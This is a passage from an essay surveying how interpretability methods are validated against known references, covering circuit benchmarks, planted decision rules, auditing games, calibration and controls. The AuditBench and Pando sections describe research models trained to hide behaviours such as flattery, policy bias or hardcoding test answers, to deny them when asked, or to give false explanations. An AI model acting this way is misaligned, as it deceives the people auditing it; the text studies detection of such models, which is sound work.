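| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with counterfactual prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
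| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD in the table and the worst edge recovery. Information flow routes, a method that compares the activations at either end of an edge without intervening, recovers edges as well as the inputs version of EAP-IG but has a far worse CMD.

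Exact patching is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, and they suggest this may be why it did badly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because noisy scores should bring the result towards 0.5 rather than well below it. They also point out that patching one edge at a time can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many edges together.

The table's two columns come from different models, and a method may suit one model better than the other, so the table doesn't establish that CMD is misleading. A CMD score for the model with the known circuit would help to distinguish these two possibilities. The edge-recovery column also covers only one model, on which even random scores reached 0.44. By contrast, Gupta and colleagues compared methods on 16 models, and ACDC, which also intervenes on edges directly, was among the best.

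MIB's second track, which looks for a procedure's intermediate results in a language model, has no such answer key. In two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues seemed to find the carry in Llama's activations when the main and donor sums differed only in whether the ones digits produced a carry. The same test failed with randomly chosen donor sums. They think the activations probably held the answer's tens digit, which had changed along with the carry in the original pairs. A proposed procedure is still a hypothesis under test, so it can't serve as a trusted reference.

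### Planting a decision rule

*Pando* uses a much larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, but plants only a decision rule in it. The researchers sampled decision trees that depend on one to four of ten input fields, such as an AI system's level of oversight. One tree outputs "yes" for a request when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. They fine-tuned each copy of Gemma on 100,000 examples of a tree's decisions and kept the copies that got more than 95% of validation examples right.

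Some copies also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation based on unrelated fields, and the rest received no training in explaining themselves. Four tree depths, three kinds of explanation, three scenarios and 20 models per combination make 720 models.

The researchers varied the explanations because a model may simply reveal its rule when someone asks. If it does, an experimenter who also looks inside could wrongly credit the interpretability tool. *Pando* includes a proof of this point. Let D be the answers an evaluator has already seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Adding W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

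√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W provides about Y beyond what the evaluator already has. If this is 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the answer away, the gain is zero.

To compare tools, the researchers gave GPT-5.1 the model's answers to ten inputs, together with one tool's output on those inputs, and asked it to infer the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the inferred rule to 90 other inputs. The table gives the percentage of the fine-tuned model's decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

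| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation training | Truthful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
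| None, but a vote among possible trees replaces the language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each field would affect the choice between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching, a related method, was the most useful tool. The logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into token predictions, gave no reliable benefit, and neither did sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best.

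Further analysis suggested that gradients reflect which fields affect the decision, while the other tools mostly reflect which fields are present and their values. That would explain the results, since the model must represent all ten fields to read them, including those that don't affect its decision.

The benefit of gradients is small, however. The last row of the table is for a program that was given only the ten answers, listed decision trees consistent with them, and predicted by a vote among those trees. It almost matched relevance patching on the models with false explanations and slightly beat plain gradients. The program had an advantage because it assumed that the rule was a tree, but much of what gradients added was apparently available by making better use of the answers alone. For rules with four fields, relevance patching reached only 60.8%, while copying the answer to the most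 similar known input reached 59.0%.

A planted rule specifies exactly which inputs matter, and the researchers know this without using any of the tools. But the rule describes the model's behaviour, and they do not claim that Gemma stores it as a tree. A model could implement the same rule internally in many ways, as with the two ways to compute XOR. Researchers can therefore use these models to test whether a tool picks out the right fields, but not whether it finds the right circuit.

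### Models that hide a behaviour

Auditing games use a less exact reference, which is an undesirable behaviour that one group trains into a model. Auditors who don't know what the behaviour is then try to find it. In a game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward. People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

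In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent to make the game repeatable. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it.

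Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of good evasions, while a stricter one, KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times for each model and tool.

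The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, such as unfinished documents for the target to continue, and raised success to 58.0% without looking inside the target. Tools that read or changed activations helped only on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered average success by more than three percentage points.

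In one case, an auditor using sparse autoencoders detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 without them. The autoencoders' features included AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the auditor topics to ask about. But this model was one of twelve that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the tools may work unusually well on it. Two tools that only supplied varied prompts found the same bias in 15 runs.

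A low success rate may reflect a weak auditor rather than an uninformative tool. One audited model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Sparse autoencoder features gave a useful clue by pointing to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The researchers know which behaviour they planted, and they checked that every model displayed it more often than the original Llama. They don't know how the model produces it, so they can't use an auditing game to check a claim about a circuit. The answer key is also incomplete because the original Llama had quirks of its own, and an auditor that reports one of these may be right but get no credit.

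These models are similar in size and general ability to the systems people want to audit. But their hidden behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. Prompting with unfinished documents also worked best on the models trained on documents, perhaps because it led them to reproduce their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues warn against relying on a benchmark with only one kind of training, and it remains unclear how well such results transfer to other models.

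### Circuits that people have worked out by hand

Published circuits such as the one for IOI need no artificial training, so they do best on resemblance. They are weak on independence because researchers found them largely with the same methods the circuits are now used to test.

Gupta and colleagues checked this circuit on 10,000 IOI prompts by replacing each head's output with its output on another prompt. Some heads outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. The circuit includes backup heads, so weak heads inside it are not surprising, but strong heads outside it are a more serious problem for using the circuit as an answer key. Replacing the output of the first feed-forward network changed the answer almost every time, but Wang and colleagues had not studied that component, and the researchers who later tested ACDC counted it as outside the circuit.

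Lindner and colleagues warn that even a careful analysis can be incomplete or inaccurate, as the simple account of induction heads was. We can therefore use a hand-analysed circuit to test whether an automated method reproduces expert work, but not to decide which is right when the two disagree.

### Certainty comes at the cost of realism

Researchers know what every weight in a Tracr model is for, but the model looks very little like one trained on text. InterpBench's models look more natural, and researchers know what each component should contribute. Pando and AuditBench use real language models, but researchers know only a rule the model follows or a behaviour it has. Researchers want to explain GPT-2 small itself, but they aren't certain of its mechanism.

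Attempts to make a model more realistic have tended to make its mechanism less certain, and vice versa. Compressing Tracr's sorting model made it more realistic but changed how it stored positions. Gupta and colleagues' strictness loss made the mechanism more certain, but networks trained without it behaved slightly more like ordinary ones in the tests with ACDC, though that difference is too small to rely on. The trade-off is also not inevitable, since Gupta and colleagues hope to build several circuits into one model, which would make it more realistic without necessarily making the circuits less certain.

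Built-in mechanisms are unnaturally tidy. A search method may succeed on them because each variable has its own component, whereas an ordinary model might spread a variable over hundreds. The usual defence of these tests is that a method that fails an easy case is unlikely to work on harder ones. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on compiled models as a "minimum bar" rather than full validation, and Pando makes a similar argument about its decision trees.

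I think the reply is right in general, but it assumes that the artificial model is easier for the method being tested, which isn't always true. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, perhaps because training continued until the models passed every test. They suspect that this is why EAP and subnetwork probing, which both depend on gradients, did poorly. An ordinary model might not have this problem, so the two methods' poor results are weaker evidence against them than they first appear.

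Before rejecting a method that fails on a built-in mechanism, researchers should find out why it failed and whether the same cause is present in ordinary models. Pando's negative results are fairly convincing because its models are ordinary language models with a little extra training. Gradients also extracted some information about the same decisions, so the models did contain information that a method could find.

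| Kind of reference | Is the mechanism known independently? | Does the model really use it? | Does it resemble models of interest? | What it can be trusted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs (Tracr) | Yes, down to the weights | Yes, though which edges count depends on the ablation | Very little | Exposing basic faults in a method |
| Networks trained to use a circuit (InterpBench, and one model in MIB) | Mostly: people chose it, but interchange interventions certify it | Yes for differences between inputs, though spare parts may supply constants | Partly: natural-looking weights, but tiny models with one task | Comparing methods that search for components and edges |
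| Planted decision rules (Pando) | Yes for the rule, no for its implementation | The decisions follow the rule on over 95% of validation examples | Fairly well, though the rules are simple | Testing whether a tool identifies the inputs that matter |
| Planted hidden behaviours (AuditBench) | Yes for the behaviour, no for its mechanism | The models display the behaviour, but may have other quirks | Well in size and ability, less well in how the behaviour arose | Testing whether a tool helps an auditor find a problem |
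| Circuits analysed by hand (IOI) | No, or only partly | Partly: the circuit omits components that matter | Fully, for the model that people analysed | Testing whether a method reproduces expert findings |

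## How is a score calibrated before it is trusted?

In a calibration study, researchers test a score on systems with known mechanisms before they use it on an ordinary model. Because they know which explanations of these systems are right, they can count how often the score passes a false explanation and how often it fails a true one.

### The steps of a calibration study

1. Collect explanations whose verdicts are known, some true and some false, from systems with built-in mechanisms.
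2. Include near misses among the false ones, such as a circuit with one wrong component. A score may reject every random circuit and still accept these, and a search method is more likely to return a near miss than a random circuit.
3. Fix the threshold for a pass before scoring these cases. A threshold chosen to separate these particular cases will look better on them than on others.
4. Count both kinds of error: false explanations that pass and true explanations that fail.
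5. Apply the score to explanations whose verdicts nobody knows, with the same threshold and the same kind of ablation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a threshold passes 90 of 100 true explanations and 30 of 100 false ones. Researchers then apply it to 1,000 new candidates, of which 20% are true. A stricter threshold passes 60 of 100 true explanations and 5 of 100 false ones.

| Invented example, 1,000 candidates | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
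|---|---|---|
| True explanations that pass (of 200) | 180 | 120 |
| False explanations that pass (of 800) | 240 | 40 |
| Share of passes that are right | 180 / 420 = 43% | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| True explanations that fail | 20 | 80 |

The lenient threshold passes 90% of true explanations, but most of the explanations that pass are false, so it suits someone who wants a shortlist for further tests. The strict threshold suits someone who will act on a single explanation, because a pass is more reliable, though it rejects four times as many true explanations.

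The 75% is less certain than it looks. If 5 of 100 false explanations pass, the 95% interval for their underlying pass rate runs from about 2% to 11%. With the other numbers unchanged, the share of passing explanations that are correct could be from 57% to 90%.

The measured error rate also depends on which false explanations are used. Suppose half of the 100 were random circuits, none of which passed the strict threshold, and half were near misses, of which five passed. The error rate for near misses is then 10%, not 5%. If all 800 false candidates in practice are near misses, 80 will pass, and only 60% of passes will be right.

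The share of true candidates is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody knows how many of the circuits a search method finds in an ordinary model are true. If it were 5% instead of 20%, only 39% of passes under the strict threshold would be right. Researchers can still report the ratio of the pass rates for true and false candidates, 60 / 5 = 12, which does not depend on this share. Readers can multiply their own prior odds that a candidate is true by this ratio to get the odds after it passes.

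### Published circuits against random ones

Few researchers have measured both error rates for a circuit score, but many use controls. A positive control is a case where a sound method must find something, and a null control is one where it must find nothing. Researchers can't estimate an error rate from a few controls, but a failed control is a good reason not to use the score in that setting.

Shi and colleagues used both in 2024. Their positive controls were two circuits in compiled Tracr models, one that computes the proportion of "x" characters and one that reverses a sequence. They ran three strict tests on these and on four circuits that people had found in trained models:

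- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should reveal nothing about how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

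| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of "x" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both compiled circuits passed, which is reassuring, but two cases are little evidence of how often true circuits pass. Even if only 22% of true circuits passed, two out of two would pass about one time in twenty.

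The equivalence and independence tests also pass a circuit unless the data show a difference, so a test with too few prompts would pass almost anything. The failures in the table show that the tests can detect some faults. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests miss a fault, and readers need that error rate to interpret a pass.

Shi and colleagues then compared the four circuits from trained models with random ones. They made 100 random circuits of a given size by joining random paths from the input to the output. To pass, a published circuit had to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits, with 95% confidence, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the full model's size. The induction and Docstring circuits passed against random circuits that were 30% of the full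 model's size.

These results rule out the possibility that the circuits are faithful by luck, but random circuits are an easy control to beat. A random circuit with 90% of a model's edges will usually lack at least one edge that the task needs. The greater-than circuit beat such circuits even though Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, without reducing faithfulness. Circuits with a few edges swapped, like those Geng and colleagues made, are a harder test.

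One of the checks exposed a fault in the score. Removing a whole model should do at least as much damage as removing one circuit from it, but with resampling, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more. This did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially under resampling.

### When a positive control fails

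A failed positive control can keep researchers from treating a low score as a negative result when the measurement could not have detected the effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement problems from a research programme on how language models refuse harmful requests. As a remedy, it proposes a ladder of comparisons: a floor, a matched null, the measurement itself, and a band of positive controls. A low measurement is evidence of absence only if the positive controls score clearly above the null.

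One experiment tested whether the direction that represents refusal lies inside a "moral subspace", three dimensions of activation space that distinguish moral content. Each direction's score was the fraction of its length that falls inside the subspace. Moral directions that were not used to build the subspace served as positive controls. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the token just before the model's answer, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations had a 95th percentile of 0.557. Because even the positive controls scored below that threshold, a low score for refusal could not show that refusal was separate from morality.

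The cause was that activations at this token vary in only a few dimensions. A common estimate of the effective number is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. Ten equal variances give 10, while one dominant variance gives about 1. Here the ratio was 14.7, compared with 40 or more where the model reads the request itself. In a space of 14.7 dimensions, any three hold on average 3 / 14.7 of a random direction's squared length, or √(3 / 14.7) = 0.45 of its length.

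The moral directions were indistinguishable from random ones, so the measurement is useless at that token. Reblitz-Richardson overstates the result by saying that the moral directions scored below random ones. The 0.557 is the 95th percentile of the random directions' scores, and a typical random direction would score about 0.45, which is within the moral directions' range.

### Other failures that looked like findings

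A null based on random directions can also fail when one dimension dominates the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension accounts for 59% of the variance. Random directions that match this variance nearly all point along that dimension, so they overlap with any subspace that includes it. The 95th percentile of their overlap was 0.92, compared with 0.26 in OLMo, which left almost no room for a real finding to score higher. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation raised Qwen's participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions share the variance, from 1.0 to 39.

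This repair also needs to be checked. OLMo has no such dominant dimension, so the repair should leave its result unchanged, and it did. But on one measurement, two reasonable repairs gave opposite results. After rescaling, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10. After deleting the dominant dimensions, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that when repairs disagree, researchers should change the prompt format or the token they measure instead of choosing a repair.

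A dominant dimension can distort some measurements without distorting others. In Llama-3.1-8B, one dimension accounts for 32% of the variance. It distorted the results at the tokens of the request but not at the token where the model decides whether to refuse, although Reblitz-Richardson had suspected that it distorted all the results for that model.

Another problem was a check that had no upper limit. Reblitz-Richardson added up how much each part of OLMo contributed to the refusal direction and divided the sum by the true total. The ratio should have been 1 but was 3.05, and it passed because the rule required only that it be at least 0.90. The calculation had omitted a rescaling step that OLMo applies to each block's output, and including it brought the ratio to 0.9999. The new rule requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

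Two other results came from measuring where the outcome could hardly change. In one, Reblitz-Richardson inserted text into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Incriminating text made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, while exculpatory text reversed none of its seven refusals of harmful requests. In a later series of increasingly strong excuses, however, the strongest reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat. The first test had made it seem that reasoning could only make the model more cautious, but the model refused those harmful requests firmly to begin with, and 0 out of 7 is compatible with a true reversal rate of up to about 43%, by the rule of thumb 3/n.

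In the second result, most of the apparent difference between Llama and OLMo depended on which layer was patched. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations to add or remove harmful content and measured which had more effect on refusal. At layer 16, the asymmetry was +0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, where a positive value means that adding harmful content had more effect. But Llama's answer was already settled before layer 16, so removing harmful content there came too late. At layer 12, the values were −0.28 and −0.54, and the difference between the models fell from 1.03 to 0.26.

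A control using random directions also undermined an apparently causal result. In an earlier test, pushing Llama's activations along a "harm" direction had reversed 23% of its replies. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test at two strengths and added 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harm direction reversed no replies, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 61% of the close cases reversed at one strength and 83% at the other. The number of reversed replies was therefore no evidence that the harm direction had a special role.

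These examples make a good case for controls, but they do not show how well the ladder works in general. Each comes from one or two of four models in a single research programme, and they include only failures that someone caught. Reblitz-Richardson also published a claim that, by one measure, a model's late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones. Correcting for the size of the activations reduced the ratio to about 2. The ladder did not reveal this error, which came to light in a fresh reading of the results after publication.

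The checks can also give false alarms. A rule based on the participation ratio alone would have rejected GPT-OSS's decision token, even though the positive controls there scored 0.53 and the null 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the final decision on how the controls compare with the null.

### Ten test cases for an audit

An audit with several parts needs a known case for each kind of mistake it might make. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) sets this requirement for an audit of world models for control, which are networks that predict how actions will change an environment so that an agent can plan. The audit's reference is what happens in the environment rather than the model's own behaviour, but researchers could calibrate a circuit score in the same way.

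The audit first checks whether a quantity such as an animal's speed can be read from the model's representation of the current situation. It then checks whether the same readout can detect the real effect of an action. It compares the model's predicted effect with the real one only if both checks succeed, because a poor readout could otherwise be mistaken for a poor prediction.

Before applying the audit to trained models, Vakalis required it to give the right verdict on ten artificial cases:

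- The model contains the quantity and predicts it correctly.
- The model contains the quantity but predicts its changes wrongly.
- The model does not contain the quantity at all.
- The quantity changes so slowly that predicting no change looks accurate.
- The data have fewer independent dimensions than they appear to have.
- Someone has shuffled the actions.
- The outcomes are random, so only their average is predictable.
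- The correct average is not itself a possible outcome.
- Someone has rotated the coordinates, which should make no difference.
- Training and test data overlap, in which case the audit must stop.

The audit passed all ten. The second case is a good near miss because such a model would pass any test of what it represents. But one case of each kind is too few to estimate how often the audit makes a given mistake, and Vakalis says only that the cases validate the procedure and its stopping rules.

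On a simulated running cheetah, three trained models passed both preliminary checks, but their predictions of an action's effect were worse than predicting no effect, with R² between −6.33 and −3.36 (1 would be perfect). The readout is a weak measure, explaining only 13% to 20% of the variation in the real effects, but that weakness is unlikely to account for errors this large.

Vakalis also tried to build a closure target, a set of quantities sufficient to predict the task's outcome through a series of actions. Before scoring any model against the target, Vakalis required it to pass checks of its rank (the number of independent quantities it contained), its stability and its difference from chance. Its rank was zero, which, taken literally, means that the actions had no predictable structure to capture.

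The fault was in how Vakalis had labelled the actions. Each sample of the environment had its own randomly chosen actions in numbered slots, so "action 3" could be one movement in one sample and a different movement in another. Combining the samples by slot number mixed unrelated effects. The actions did have measurable effects, but this analysis could not show how many dimensions those effects had.

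Vakalis withheld the target instead of relaxing the threshold, and used the task's own quantities for the main results. A redesigned target with shared actions passed its checks only for actions of a fixed size. When Vakalis first used this target to audit trained models, all 24 tests stopped at the preliminary checks and produced no result about the models' predictions. This is frustrating, but much better than reporting 24 failures that the readout might have caused.

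### Would another training run look the same?

Some null controls require training the model again. Two runs of the same training differ because of random choices such as the order of the data. Some of the difference between a model before and after fine-tuning may therefore come from those choices, though researchers often attribute it to the kind of training. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the apparent effect a rerun would produce anyway.

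They recorded which sparse-autoencoder features were active together in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B and kept the 10,000 strongest links as a graph. The distance between two graphs is the fraction of their combined links that appear in only one of them. They then compared each fine-tuned model's distance from the original with the distances between reruns.

The table covers three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. A run is "outside" if it is further from the original than any two reruns are from each other.

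| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the original model | Runs outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT clearly changes the graph by more than a rerun does. The main SFT model is 17.8 standard deviations from the mean distance between reruns, but four reruns are too few to support the tiny probability this figure would suggest. If fine-tuning changed nothing beyond what a rerun changes, the original model would behave like one more run. With k reruns, each of the k + 1 models would then be equally likely to stand apart from the rest, so the original would do so with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1). For four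 reruns this is 1/5, however large the distance.

A researcher needs at least 19 reruns, all closer to one another than to the original, to reach the usual 5% significance level. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all were outside, which lowers the limit to 1/21. The argument assumes that the original is comparable to a rerun, which is questionable because every run starts from the original.

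Chen and colleagues also found an unexpected source of noise. Building the same graph on a different type of GPU changed it by about as much as retraining the model did. An earlier version of their analysis mixed GPU types, and in it the number of DPO runs outside rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training got longer. They took this as an effect of more training, but withdrew the claim when the counts on one type of GPU were 3, 1 and 3.

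SFT served as the positive control for the other kinds of training. On general text, the method detected SFT, so its failure to detect GRPO is somewhat informative, although it could still have missed a change that all the GRPO runs share. On the function-calling tasks used for training, the method did not detect even SFT, so Chen and colleagues drew no conclusion about GRPO on those tasks.

Even after calibration, a difference may not be a difference in mechanism. Chen and colleagues tested this by disrupting the features that appeared only in the SFT graph, which affected the fine-tuned model's output much more than disrupting random features did. But relative to features found only in the original model's graph, the SFT-only features had less effect in the fine-tuned model than in the original at two of the three graph sizes tested. This is the opposite of what we would expect if SFT had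 created a new mechanism. The third size failed a faithfulness check. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SFT changes which features are active together, but not that it changes the mechanism.

### What a confidence interval covers

Scores also vary with the prompts and interventions that researchers happen to test. Researchers often watch the results as they come in, which an ordinary confidence interval does not account for because it assumes that the number of tests was fixed in advance.

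Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, solves this problem with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each number of tests, with the guarantee that

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here θ is the average score over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions, and δ is the allowed error, such as 5%. Because the guarantee covers all the intervals at once, researchers can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time.

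The simplest version divides the allowed error probability, δ, among all possible sample sizes. The interval after n tests gets δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. For scores between 0 and 1, the half-width is then √(ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)). After 2,000 tests with δ = 5%, this is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval with a fixed sample size.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. In this version, a hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against a proposed value m of the average. The gambler chooses λ from earlier results, and each new score B multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(B − m). If m is correct, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The method therefore rejects every m for which the capital has reached 20. For example, with m = 0.5 and λ fixed at 0.5, each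 score of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.25, so 14 such scores in a row from the start are enough to reject 0.5.

Asiaee tested these guarantees on a small image classifier by running the same evaluation 500 times, checking the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true average, which Asiaee estimated separately from 100,000 tests, in 96.6% of the runs. This is also a calibration study, but it calibrates the interval rather than the score.

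A narrow interval around a self-referential score shows that further tests of the same kind would give nearly the same average, but not that the average measures the mechanism. Asiaee separates the problem of estimating the average (estimation) from that of establishing that it measures the mechanism (identification), and says that the method addresses only estimation.

On the IOI task, Asiaee restored the activations of circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads in a corrupted run of GPT-2 small, and all five recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the model's behaviour. Using betting intervals, Asiaee certified that the true average was at least 95% for each circuit. The five circuits can't all be complete accounts of the mechanism, because the three-head circuit contains only name movers and leaves out the heads that detect the repeated name. It probably scores well because its restored activations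 already reflect what the missing heads computed.

A random choice of units can also receive a certificate. In the image classifier, Asiaee kept a random 256 of the 512 units in one layer and swapped each unit's activation with probability 0.1. The reduced network agreed with the original in 95.4% of tests, and 249 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. The certificate is correct, but it is not evidence that the right units were kept. When Asiaee raised the swap probability to 0.5, agreement fell to 52.1%.

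Another method of removing units, which Asiaee calls hard pruning, gave only about 10% agreement even when it kept 384 units, roughly the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. Keeping 384 random units gave 98.8%. The method may be that bad, or the experiment may have applied it incorrectly. Further tests would narrow the interval around 10% in either case, but a positive control, such as a reduced network built to give the same answers under the same pruning procedure, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

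Two scores for the same explanation can also differ even when both have narrow intervals. At a swap probability of 0.5, Asiaee gave one reduced network a score of 0.674 by counting matching answers and 0.578 by using a measure based on KL divergence. The two intervals did not overlap, but both can be right because they estimate different averages.

An interval can't show that a score is circular either. For example, a local replacement model's output matches the original model's whatever features it uses, so testing more prompts would only narrow the interval around 100%. Testing a single deliberately wrong set of features would be enough to detect the problem, because it would also score 100%.

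## Do results on known systems carry over to naturally trained models?

An error rate measured on models with planted mechanisms applies to ordinary models only if the two kinds of model are alike in whatever causes the errors. In the invented calibration example, passing the strict threshold multiplied the odds that an explanation was true by 60 / 5 = 12. If ordinary models contain more redundant components, the same threshold might pass 30% of false explanations instead of 5%, and a pass would then multiply the odds by only 60 / 30 = 2. Nobody can measure the error rate on ordinary models directly, because that would require knowing which explanations of them are false.

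Some findings do not carry over even from one kind of text to another in the same model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified from chat transcripts but that failed to generalise to web text.

Researchers can get indirect evidence by testing their tools on naturally arising behaviours whose causes they can check by experiment. They can also plant the same behaviour in several ways and see whether a tool's success depends on how it was planted.

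### Testing explanations of natural behaviour

A good explanation of a model's behaviour should help people predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used it to test interpretability tools on mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds test cases in four steps:

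1. The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting each one.
3. Opus 4.6 edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 counts how often the behaviour occurs.
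4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation that Opus 4.6 has written, and only the well-supported cases remain.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11 despite the parameter names. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When Opus 4.6 renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

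| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename the parameters "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs in the function | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Show the function without the code around it | 93% |

CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues leave out edits with effects in between, such as asking for bugs, which lowered the rate by 44 points.

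The gap between the two thresholds reduces the risk of mistaking chance variation for an effect. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after it, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. An edit with no effect would appear to move such a rate by 50 points only about once in 10,000 trials.

The labels come from these measured rates, not from the explanations Opus 4.6 writes. Karvonen and colleagues say many of those explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. In the randomNum case, Opus 4.6 dismissed the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate.

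### Three tools that gave no benefit

Karvonen and colleagues then asked a language model to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In one condition, this predictor saw only the transcript, meaning the original prompt and Gemma's answer. In the others, it could also make up to five calls to one of these tools:

- **An activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
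- **A natural-language autoencoder (NLA)** writes a free-form description of the activation at a chosen token.
- **A sparse autoencoder** lists the features most active at a chosen token, with a short description of each.

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. The table shows how well three predictors distinguished true from false claims in a set of 1,294 about Gemma. Each number is an AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one.

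| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
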